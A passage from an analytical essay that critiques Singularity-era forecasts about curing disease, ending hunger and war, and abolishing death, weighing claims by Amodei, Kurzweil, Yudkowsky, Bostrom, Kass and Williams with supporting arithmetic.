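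Amodei has since called for regulators to move faster when a drug works exceptionally well. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, answered that a better drug doesn't by itself speed up the proof. She is right about outcomes that take a fixed time, such as five years without a relapse, but a trial that counts deaths reaches a result sooner when the drug is much better. Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants regulators to demand less from them.

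His figures for cancer don't quite fit together. He wrote that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year for decades, so that people were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and that reductions of 95% or more seemed possible with AI. At 2% a year, 50 years of progress lower the death rate by 64% and 100 years lower it by 87%:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64, \qquad 1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

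At that pace, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years, so even a full century of compressed progress would not achieve it. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster progress in biology would not repeat. Still, the 87% reduction expected from a century at that pace would save more than eight million lives a year at today's numbers. Amodei also said that cancer might be the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely, and that some rare kinds could persist.

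He was less careful about lifespan. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, and he called another doubling, to 150, "on trend". He admitted that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would take different methods, which makes the trend very weak evidence for a second doubling. Because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, adding 75 years to adult life by cutting death rates alone would mean dividing them by more than 600. He thought a lifespan of 150 might be enough to reach longevity escape velocity.

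Some readers thought his forecast was too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for years, when nothing obvious would stop it there. Amodei had already written in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. Much greater intelligence could certainly reduce the number of experiments and failures, but it is hard to see how it could shorten a patient's five years of follow-up, unless it could predict human outcomes so well that doctors and regulators no longer needed to observe them.

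### The promises of 2026

In August 2026 Amodei wrote on Twitter that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". A year earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power. By August 2026 the world's AI data centres used an estimated 30 gigawatts, though mostly for other purposes.

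In September Anthropic announced a discovery of the kind Amodei had predicted. About 950 copies of its AI, Claude, did most of the work of searching a huge DNA database on their own and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that the company's experts did not know what the system does, so nobody can say whether it will be useful. The search supports *Think Twice*, because the DNA was already in the database and nobody had noticed the pattern. Finding out what the enzymes do will require laboratory work, which CRISPR's history suggests can take a long time.

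On 23 September, Amodei said that AI could cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he thought this was possible if researchers used AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, a condition that Mion's headline omits. He also admitted that it sounded hard to achieve.

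By November Amodei sounded much surer. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and in a video for investors he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, and that several doctors objected too. In their letter to the same investors, the founders were more careful and wrote of "potentially curing" such diseases. They also wrote that Anthropic's technology can cut the time needed to write reports on clinical trials from months to minutes, which is useful but doesn't shorten the years patients spend in the trials.

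Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a shorter timeline the same month. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes him as expecting "real significant strides" in biology, health and curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months. He also spoke of "death becoming a choice", for which he gave no date, and said all of this was possible.

| Forecast | What it says | When it can be checked |
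|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50–100 years of biological progress in the 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | 2031–2036, if it arrived in 2026 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Most diseases cured in 5–10 years, if researchers use AI at every stage | 2031–2036 |
| Brockman, November 2026 | "Real significant strides" in curing diseases within 12–18 months | November 2027 to May 2028 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past" in under ten years | by November 2036 |

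Brockman's forecast has the earliest deadline, May 2028, but it will be hard to judge because almost any approved drug could count as a significant stride. Zasocitinib may well be approved before then, but general-purpose AI did not discover it, so its approval would be little evidence of what such AI can do. A drug that general-purpose AI starts designing today would have almost no chance of finishing its trials by the deadline.

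Amodei's statement to investors is much easier to test. If "relics of the past" means a 95% fall in cancer deaths, the death rate would have to fall by about 26% a year for ten years, compared with the 2% he cited. If the drop came only at the end, as new drugs finished their trials, it would have to be steeper. Under the seven-and-a-half-year schedule in the example, drugs that AI designed at the end of 2026 would reach patients in mid-2034, leaving about two years for deaths to fall that far. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, gave Transformer an answer that fits the evidence better. He said no when asked whether AI will cure cancer, but "absolutely yes" when asked whether it will be a critical part of how people do so.

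## Ending hunger and political conflict

The tractability premise also has to hold for hunger and war. People cause much of the world's hunger and all of its wars, and unlike tumours, they bargain and break promises. Knowing how to grow more food or build better defences may therefore not be enough to end either.

### Making food cheap

Advocates expected machines, factories and economic growth to make food so cheap that nobody would go without it. The most ambitious hope was molecular nanotechnology, with which a household could make its own food using one of Drexler's assemblers, raw material and sunlight. The designs might still be expensive, just as software companies charge a lot for programs that cost almost nothing to copy.

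Kurzweil also proposed growing meat without animals. In an essay on cloning, he wrote that factories could grow muscle tissue directly. Billions of pounds of meat would in effect come from a single animal, which could "eliminate human hunger". In a passage on world hunger from his 2005 book, reproduced on the quotation page *in vitro meat*, he promised extremely low cost and no animal suffering. He thought such meat would follow his law of accelerating returns, as computer chips had.

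Raising fewer animals for meat would save a lot of crops. On the podcast *The Global Race to Reinvent Meat* (Bateman and Friedrich, 2026), Friedrich said that it takes nine calories of crops to produce one calorie of chicken. If cultured chicken needed only three, someone who ate 200 calories of it a day instead of ordinary chicken would free 1,200 calories of crops, more than half of what another person needs. The comparison between cultured meat and computer chips is weak. Chips became cheap because engineers kept shrinking transistors, whereas muscle cells stay the same size and need nutrients. Most hungry people can't afford even ordinary chicken, so cultured meat would help them mainly by lowering the price of grain.

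In a later forecast, Kurzweil expected that cheap energy would provide clean water and that AI-controlled buildings would grow fruit and vegetables. He also predicted that by the early 2020s people would print a significant fraction of the products they use, which did not happen. Indoor farms mostly grow salad and herbs, because lighting a field of wheat would cost far more than the wheat is worth.

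Economic growth has the best record of the three. More than a third of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and about a tenth do now, mainly because China, India and their neighbours grew richer. Faster growth would help a great deal, provided it reached the people who are hungry. An income takes 55 years to triple if it grows by 2% a year, and less than 12 if it grows by 10%.

### Drexler against Smalley

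Nanotechnology would make the biggest difference to prices, but chemists disagreed about whether it was possible. Richard Smalley criticized Drexler's proposed assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine would have to control every atom near a chemical reaction to control the reaction, and that each atom would need its own arm. The arms would not all fit because they are also made of atoms, which Smalley called the "fat fingers" problem. He also thought that atoms would stick to the arms and could not be released, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

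Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would only position molecules and let ordinary chemistry do the rest, much as enzymes do. In a December 2003 exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they work in water, where nobody can build with steel or silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, with computer-controlled conveyors bringing the molecules together. Smalley was not satisfied and accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children" with stories of self-replicating robots.

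Smalley's argument about fingers fails because Drexler had not designed the machine it describes, and because ribosomes already put molecules together in a chosen order. His question about chemistry is much better, because a machine that copies itself needs reactions varied enough to make all its own parts, and Drexler had calculations for such reactions but no working example. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee similarly concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be, and it recommended experiments.

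In 2013 chemists in Manchester built a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than a ribosome. No one has built a general assembler. A superintelligence could probably find out sooner whether one is possible, but it could not make one if the chemistry doesn't allow it.

### Hunger where there is enough food

Farmers already grow enough food to end hunger, so ending it doesn't depend on winning that argument. The world's food supply provides nearly 3,000 calories per person per day. The UN's food agencies estimated that about 673 million people, 8.2% of the world, went hungry in 2024. If each of them lacked 400 calories a day, about 1% of the world's food would have made up the shortfall.

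The economist Amartya Sen explained in his 1981 book *Poverty and Famines* how people can starve when there is enough to eat. They also need a means of getting food, such as land, wages or a right to public relief. A labourer who buys his rice may starve even after a good harvest if the price doubles or he loses his job.

Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. He calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Some scholars think the official harvest figures understate the shortage, but they don't deny that the poorest labourers died while other people in the province had enough to eat.

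Advocates of abundance can reasonably reply that if the price of rice fell by 90%, a labourer who could afford only half the rice he needs could then buy five times what he needs. A household machine that made food would help even people with no wages. Extreme abundance would therefore make the kind of hunger Sen described rare.

The Singularity would do much less to end hunger where somebody deliberately keeps food from people. According to an international report on food crises, about 295 million people in 53 countries and territories suffered acute hunger in 2024, and conflict was the main cause for nearly half of them. In Sudan and Gaza, where UN-backed monitors have confirmed famines since 2024, relief agencies said they had food they could not deliver. An army that blocks food deliveries could also seize machines that make food.

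*Feed the World*, from Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, reports that 113 million people faced acute hunger in 2018 and expresses the hope that exponential technologies will bring the world "ever closer to terminating global food shortages". The count has since more than doubled, partly because monitors now cover more people. War has contributed more to the increase than any lack of technology.

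Sen also observed that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy, where elections and a free press give the government strong reasons to act early. If he is right, holding elections may do more to prevent famine than improving crops.

### Why people fight

People fight over scarce goods, but also because they disagree about facts or have different values. Abundance would remove many quarrels over land, oil and water. But some goods, such as the city of Jerusalem or a country's presidency, would stay scarce however much people could manufacture.

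Disagreements about facts look easier for a superintelligence to settle. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so an AI that knew which side was safer could direct traffic there and give both parties what they wanted. But people on that planet might not believe the AI, since Yudkowsky admitted that they would see the question as moral and choose sides out of loyalty to their faction.

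Real wars can start over mistaken beliefs too. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is puzzling because it is expensive, so both countries could do better by agreeing beforehand to something like the expected result. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. Country A would win a war with probability $p$, and the fighting would cost the two countries $c_A$ and $c_B$. Both prefer peace if A gets a share $x$ such that

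$$p - c_A \le x \le p + c_B.$$

If countries A and B are equally likely to win a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of what they are disputing by fighting, any split that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both than war. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, A will demand at least 60% and B will offer at most 40%. An accurate forecast that both trusted would make a deal possible again. This is probably the best argument that more intelligence would prevent wars.

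Fearon described another cause of war that intelligence does not remove. A country that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more in ten years, so its rival may attack now, even if both countries forecast everything correctly. To avoid this, they need someone who can enforce the promise.

Conflicts over values are even harder to resolve, because people who agree about every fact may still disagree about whether to punish heretics or tolerate them. If each side had a brilliant AI adviser, they might just fight more effectively. Perhaps people who understood much more would come to want the same things, but nobody knows. Building a superintelligence would also give people a new conflict, over which values it should act on.

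### An AI that respects everyone's choices

Yudkowsky's first proposal, in 2001, was to leave as many decisions as possible to individuals. The AI would try to prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and otherwise try to do what people asked. Each person would decide whether living forever is good, so its programmers would not have to. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI would respect the choices "of all sentient minds", not only those of the group that built it.

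Yudkowsky did not expect war to end just because everyone was free, immortal and rich. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, uploaded people live in roughly those conditions, peacefully and in separate communities, but Yudkowsky objected that a single aggressor is enough to start a war. If each community had its own superintelligence, he argued, one of them would eventually be hostile. With 100 communities and a 1% chance of hostility in each, the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63%. Perfect defences would create a different problem, because a ruler could torture trillions of people behind them and no one could stop it.

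He therefore expected a benevolent AI to become a "Sysop", his term for an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would make harming someone without their permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself", the kind of treaty that Fearon's rival countries lack.

Each of the six billion people then alive would get an equal share of the solar system. Counting only the planets, that is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms each, as much as a small asteroid. Even this would not abolish scarcity. If an upload and all its copies kept copying themselves, each would own less than half a kilogram after 60 doublings. To prevent this, Yudkowsky suggested requiring anyone who creates a new person to give them a minimum amount of matter or computing power. This might work, but it is a property law, and people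 could disagree about where to set the minimum.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who otherwise admired *Creating Friendly AI*, doubted in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) that an AI could respect every choice, because human wills conflict too much for everyone to choose freely. He tentatively preferred an AI that would promote happiness, growth and choice together, and side with whichever person's choice would lead to more happiness and growth. Such an AI would not be neutral, because people disagree about what growth is, as a monk and a stockbroker would. His other option was an "AI Big Brother", a dictator that would guarantee peace and prosperity and stop people from inventing dangerous technologies. He thought both options needed much more research.

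Consent is also hard to define. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from *Diaspora* about a citizen who goes mad and is too damaged to authorize help, and he asked why the citizen had not authorized it in advance. Advance consent would help adults who plan ahead, but not infants. By 2004 he worried that an AI that took a baby's wishes literally might turn the baby into a strange super-infant that never became an adult.

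### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had also come to think that individual choice was the wrong place to start, because the programmers would have to decide how different people's choices interact, and nobody could correct a mistake later. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions.

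Yudkowsky explained the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, even though he asked for A. The AI would estimate everyone's volition on every question by modeling their minds and working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

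Yudkowsky meant the AI to weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so each person in the minority would count more than six times as much as each person in the majority. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them.

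Two days after writing these rules, he decided not to lock them into the first version of the system, which he wanted to leave as open as possible. Its main job was to find out what arrangement people would want next, which could be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

One of his aims was to give people no reason to fight over the AI's values. He imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who fear ruining the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. Their best advice is not to trust his present opinions and to include all of humanity, and they should follow it themselves.

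This clever argument probably works for people who think they might be wrong. Believers who are sure that everyone would convert if they knew more can also accept it. But it gives no reason to cooperate to people who would want their religion to win even if wiser people rejected it. These people are the most likely to fight, but Yudkowsky excluded them from the example by assuming that the programmers were cautious.

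Yudkowsky also warned that perhaps only a fifth of humanity cares about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other four fifths might then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to write a bill of rights into the first version because he thought choosing the rights himself would amount to taking over the world. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could approve or reject the predicted outcome, and he thought the programmers should get at most three tries. This safeguard gives the judge enormous power, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a good future might horrify us as much as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

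Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that humanity's extrapolated wishes might never converge. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should then leave the question open or shut itself down. That may be safe, but as Hibbard noted, it does nothing to stop somebody else from building a less scrupulous AI. Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of assuming that history has a final state. This objection is less fair, because Yudkowsky did not expect people to use his system forever.

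Humanity had not agreed to Yudkowsky's plan. In a notice on Foresight's news site, *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the whole species was happy with it. Four years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he rejected the charge that his approach amounted to "declaring total war on the rest of humanity". He personally hoped that a superintelligence would set up better rules and then fade into the background, but he did not think he had the right to program that hope into it. His restraint seems sincere, but his plan would still leave a few programmers to decide how to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and people who distrusted them would have no vote.

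### Politics or rescue

Hibbard thought the Institute had neglected the question of who would build such machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion and belonging to wealthy organisations. He expected a company's AI to pursue profit and a government's to pursue power, whatever the researchers intended. He thought only a strong public movement could force those owners to serve everybody, and he wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules. He recalled that in 1977 the US government had stopped a professor from publishing his work on an encryption device, and argued that it could do the same to a small charity that was about to succeed. The government later withdrew that order. Hibbard was right that the most powerful AIs would need wealthy owners, as large companies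 now build the strongest systems in data centres that can cost far more than $5 billion.

The rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico made a broader attack on what he called superlative talk about technology. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he argued that futurists replace ordinary political goals with extreme technical ones. They talk about superabundance when, he thought, they should talk about public investment, business and general welfare, and about extreme longevity when they should talk about health care. In his view, the extreme goals have no content apart from the ordinary ones, and they "de-politicize" problems that people with different interests have to settle together. He also compared the extreme goals to the attributes of God, but his political argument does not depend on that comparison.

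Sen's work supports Carrico on hunger, because the food that hungry people lack exists and somebody has to decide who gets it. But Carrico overstated his case. A machine that could make food at home would change what people need to negotiate about, as vaccines did, so it is worth asking whether someone could build one.

An anonymous commenter under the post defended long-range forecasts on the grounds that today's politics depends on what we expect of the future. For example, if today's five-year-olds had a good chance of living for a thousand years and fifty-year-olds didn't, that would be a reason to put more money into saving five-year-olds now. Carrico answered that he did not object to foresight, but to forecasts that start from an ideal end and ignore the variety of people who have a stake in the result. Another sympathetic reader of his blog conceded that nanotechnology enthusiasts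 underrate politics, but suspected that Carrico was complaining partly because they did not share his politics. That is probably true of some of his remarks about libertarians, but the complaint that enthusiasts ignore politics doesn't depend on which party one supports.

The sociologist James Hughes agreed with much of this criticism but remained a transhumanist. He had described the early Extropians' libertarianism in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, and he argued that new technologies would benefit everyone only if democratic governments regulated them and guaranteed access. His position shows that people can want radically longer lives and still engage in politics. It also makes the promise of abundance more modest, because fulfilling it depends on winning elections as well as on inventing things.

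The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked Kurzweil's goals but disagreed with his timeline. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to end loneliness, disease and death. But he thought people still needed to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change now, even if superintelligence was possible. He preferred to work on easier questions that people would have to answer first anyway, and he thought enough clever people were already worrying about the Singularity. If forced to guess, he said, he would put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away.

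In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He noted that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, answered that humanity did not have "the luxury of first achieving universal human well-being" before dealing with advanced technology, and that different people could work on each.

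Yudkowsky was right about the timing. Progress since then has made Aaronson's guess look much too long, and Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022. His advice about war and poverty holds up better, because a superintelligence that arrives in ten years cannot feed someone who starves this year. Porter's division of labour is a reasonable answer to that, as long as some people do work on war and poverty.

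### Amodei on poverty and peace

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was less confident about poverty and peace than about medicine. He wrote that he trusted AI to invent new technologies more than he trusted it to reduce inequality, since corruption and weak institutions can keep inventions from reaching the poor. He hoped for a second Green Revolution in farming and for AI that would help governments make better economic decisions.

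His "dream scenario" was that the economies of developing countries would grow by 20% a year. He thought this would raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa, which he put at about $2,000 per person, to China's present level within five to ten years. China's income per person is about $13,000. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level only at the end of his range. Africa's population is also growing by about 2.5% a year, so reaching $13,000 per person would take nearly twelve years. No large region has ever grown that fast for so long. Still, even half that rate would be a huge improvement for people there.

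He made no such forecast about peace. He saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because both sides in a conflict can use it. AI might make courts fairer, help people get around censorship and improve public services, but it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and said it would take great sacrifice and commitment.

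He instead proposed a political strategy in which a coalition of democracies would keep the best chips from its rivals, use AI to gain a decisive military advantage, and share the benefits with countries that joined it. He hoped the rivals would eventually find it better to join than to fight. They might, if the offer were generous and they believed the coalition would keep its word. But a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have the motive Fearon described for attacking early, while it still had a chance of winning.

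## Whether ending death would be good

Hardly anyone defends cancer or famine, so the value premise is controversial mainly when applied to death. Most people would like to live longer than they probably will, but several serious thinkers have argued that death from old age is good for individuals or society, and that we would regret ending it.

Two thought experiments help show what they object to. In the first, a pill gives you ten more healthy years, after which you can take another or age and die as people do now. In the second, you choose between living forever, with no way to die, and living until you decide to end your life.

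The life with an exit is clearly the better choice, because someone who wants to live forever can still do so. Permanence adds little except the risk of being trapped in a life one no longer wants. It would protect people from ending their lives in a despair that would have passed, but a long waiting period would mostly do the same. Permanent immortality isn't available anyway, because accidents would still kill people who don't age. Most advocates of the Singularity wanted something much closer to the pill.

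### The case for longer life

In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), Yudkowsky starts with the obvious claims that you should save a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway track and cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness. The simplest rule that covers both cases is that life and health are good, while death and sickness are bad. The same rule implies that, if anyone learns how, you should save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and restore a 120-year-old who has begun to feel slightly sickly. People who support the early rescues but oppose the late ones must think that life turns from good to bad at some point, and Yudkowsky asks them "at what exact age" and why. He sees no reason for any limit, so he thinks a healthy life of any length is desirable if it is physically possible.

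The word "exact" makes the question sound harder than it is. Someone could believe that life slowly loses its value after three or four centuries without naming a specific age, just as nobody can name the minute at which evening becomes night. But that person would still have no reason to let a healthy 95-year-old die.

A more serious gap is that Yudkowsky considers one rescue at a time, and a rule that is right in each case can still have bad results when everyone follows it. Saving one 95-year-old changes almost nothing for anyone else, but saving all of them changes how many people there are and who holds the good jobs.

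A commenter under Aaronson's *The End of Suffering?* made the argument more briefly, saying that a healthy person with friends and interesting things to do would always rather live one more day than die tomorrow, and so "by induction" would want to live forever. The induction works only as long as the health, the friends and the interest last. It is a good reason to take the pill again each decade, but not to give up the right to stop.

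Bostrom (2005), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, made the case for ending death with a story. A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The victims are always the oldest, although the old in this story are as healthy as the young. For centuries no weapon can hurt the dragon, so people get used to it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and spending on the dragon grows to a seventh of the economy. When engineers find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, the king is busy hunting tigers and their petition gets lost. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality argues that being eaten is part of human dignity. A small boy says he wants his granny back, and he wins the argument. Twelve years later a missile kills the dragon, and the king is horrified that they didn't start sooner.

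The people in the story have compelling reasons to kill the dragon. Bostrom argues that our situation with ageing is "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning the same in every way that matters morally, so we have compelling reasons to end ageing. He matched the story's figures to real ones. The United States spent a seventh of its economy on health care, and his estimate of 70 deaths a minute from ageing comes to about 100,000 a day. He concluded that every year of delay is a disaster, though one can accept the analogy and still doubt that hurrying is wise.

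"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" shows well how people get used to a horror and then find reasons to approve of it. It can't show that the reasons are bad, because readers have made up their minds about the dragon long before the adviser speaks. Bostrom took most of the adviser's speech from real authors. He credits Leon Kass, and a sentence about prolonging a "mediocre life" nearly repeats one Francis Fukuyama had said in a debate. The speech leaves out the arguments both men gave for their views.

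The analogy is also incomplete, because it works well for what ageing does to the person who dies but not for what would happen to everyone else if nobody aged. A dragon attacks from outside, and killing it need not change much else, whereas ageing determines when people have children, retire and make way for others. Bostrom leaves these changes until after the victory, when the king remarks that "we have some reorganization to do". The missile also saves rich and poor at once, while real treatments might be expensive. Ageing is worse than the dragon in one respect, because it makes people frail for years before it kills them.

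### Kass on the value of a limit

Kass, a physician and ethicist, chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a 2001 essay in First Things based on a lecture he had given in Jerusalem, he first considered adding ten vigorous years to people's lives, and admitted that few would find them unwelcome. But he could find no principle for stopping at ten years, or at fifteen or twenty, and concluded that people who ask for a few more years really want never to grow old and die.

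That doesn't follow, because a person can refuse to name the year he wants to die without wanting to live forever. The lack of a principle for setting a limit is also a problem for Kass. If nobody can say why 95 is a better limit than 85, the only defense of 85 is that it is close to the current one.

Kass claimed that mortality has four benefits, the first being that it keeps us interested. He doubted that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, or that Don Juan would feel better for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. The added enjoyment would probably be less than 25%, but it would still be a gain, and tennis players already retire in their thirties and find other things to do.

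Kass also thought that the deadline of death makes us serious. Homer's gods, who live forever, are shallow and easily distracted. But Kass admitted that friendship and the desire to understand things may not need a deadline. If an earlier deadline made life better, people should prefer to die at 50 rather than 80, yet he saw no virtue in premature death. Unlike Homer's gods, people on the pill would still have deadlines, because they would face a decision every ten years and could die in an accident next week.

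Kass made a similar argument about beauty and love, which he thought depend on knowing that things pass. The last benefit he saw in mortality was moral. Only a being that can die can give its life for something, so "the immortals cannot be noble". This is true of beings that cannot die, and it is perhaps the best reason to pity them. But a firefighter who takes the pill can still die in a burning house, and running into one is braver when it risks losing centuries of life instead of decades.

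Kass's best psychological point comes from Montaigne, who noticed that he clung to life less when he was ill. Kass thought that if people stayed vigorous to the end, death would always come as a shock, even if nobody lived any longer than they do now. He is probably right, but the same objection applies equally to curing arthritis, which he doesn't oppose.

First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) uses the same point to argue against an ageless life that people can choose to end. People used to agelessness might find it almost impossible to choose death, and so go on living long after they had stopped enjoying life. The anti-aging pill makes the choice easier because it doesn't require a violent act. A person who stops taking the pill grows old in the usual way, with the slow decline that Montaigne found consoling.

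### Boredom or becoming someone else

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life must go wrong in one of two ways. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Czech play, who takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42 for 300 years. By then she is bored with everything and chooses to die.

Williams thought that certain desires, which he called categorical, give us a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book is one, but wanting dinner is not, because dinner only matters if you are going to be alive anyway. If an immortal keeps the same character and categorical desires, she will eventually fulfill them all or give up on them, and only boredom will remain. If she keeps acquiring new ones, the person alive in a thousand years will care about things that mean nothing to her now, and she has little more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's.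 Vinge's worry about the tape loop was much the same.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered the boredom part of Williams's argument in 1994. He argued that some pleasures wear out, such as climbing a mountain to prove that you can, but that others return if you leave enough time between them and so could go on forever (summarized in Against Professional Philosophy, 2020). Williams had also demanded that boredom in an endless life be unthinkable. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's reply that nobody demands this of an ordinary life. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) later distinguished several kinds of immortality and of boredom, and argued that immortality need not be boring on various combinations of them.

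*Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) gives a simple reply to the other half of the dilemma. Toddlers have good reasons to grow up, even though as adults they will want things they can't now imagine wanting. The same is true of adults, who, unlike toddlers, may have serious projects to betray. A radical of 20 may well be a conservative at 70, and even if the thought disgusts him, he would be foolish to prefer dying at 40.

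Williams made little of the fact that Elina's elixir is renewable. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012) points out that she could have taken it again after 300 years. Her elixir was in effect the pill, but each dose lasted too long. With ten-year doses, she could have stopped when she tired of life and been bored for a decade at most. John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, adds that nobody knows whether a real person would be tired of life after 342 years. He also reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's criticism that Williams's argument applies to any very long life, not just an endless one. If so, the argument is a prediction about human psychology, and people on the pill would find out for themselves whether it is true.

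If immortality were permanent, wrongly guessing that life would stay interesting would be terrible, because the boredom would never end. If people had a fixed 1% chance each century of losing interest in life for good, the chance that a given person had lost it would be about 63% after 10,000 years and over 99.99% after 100,000.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, tried to describe one way to enjoy unlimited life. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube is much more fun than solving your fiftieth. A smarter mind sees sooner that two problems are the same, so it gets bored faster with any one kind. But people have many more interesting problems than apes do, and Yudkowsky guessed that each step up in intelligence opens up more interesting problems than it makes boring. The number of problems one can write down doubles with every extra bit of description. He concluded that a mind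 could have fun forever if it kept growing and its emotions kept it involved in each part of a problem as well as the final answer. He also included increasingly complicated games with other people, because he doubted that abstract puzzles would be enough for a million years.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no proof, and counting descriptions doesn't provide one. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to multiply, but they are all the same problem to anyone who knows the method. He gets somewhat better support from the mathematical result that no single method can settle every question about whole numbers. Even a superintelligence would therefore never have a recipe for everything, though the remaining questions might not be fun. In 2009 he restated the condition in *31 Laws of Fun*, writing that people get bored when new experiences come too slowly for how fast they generalize. By then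 he considered everything he had written in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

Fun Theory may solve boredom, but only by worsening the other half of Williams's dilemma, because the mind has to keep growing and rewiring its emotions. Yudkowsky saw "no point in being too faithful to the human mode of existence". Kass had already called it confused to choose a great good on condition of "turning into someone else". In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) replied that education also transforms people, and that a person wouldn't easily cease to exist by gaining new abilities while keeping their existing memories, activities and feelings. This is convincing for each step. Over a million years the steps might leave nothing of the original person, though under the pill someone has agreed to each of them.

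### Too many people, and too few new ones

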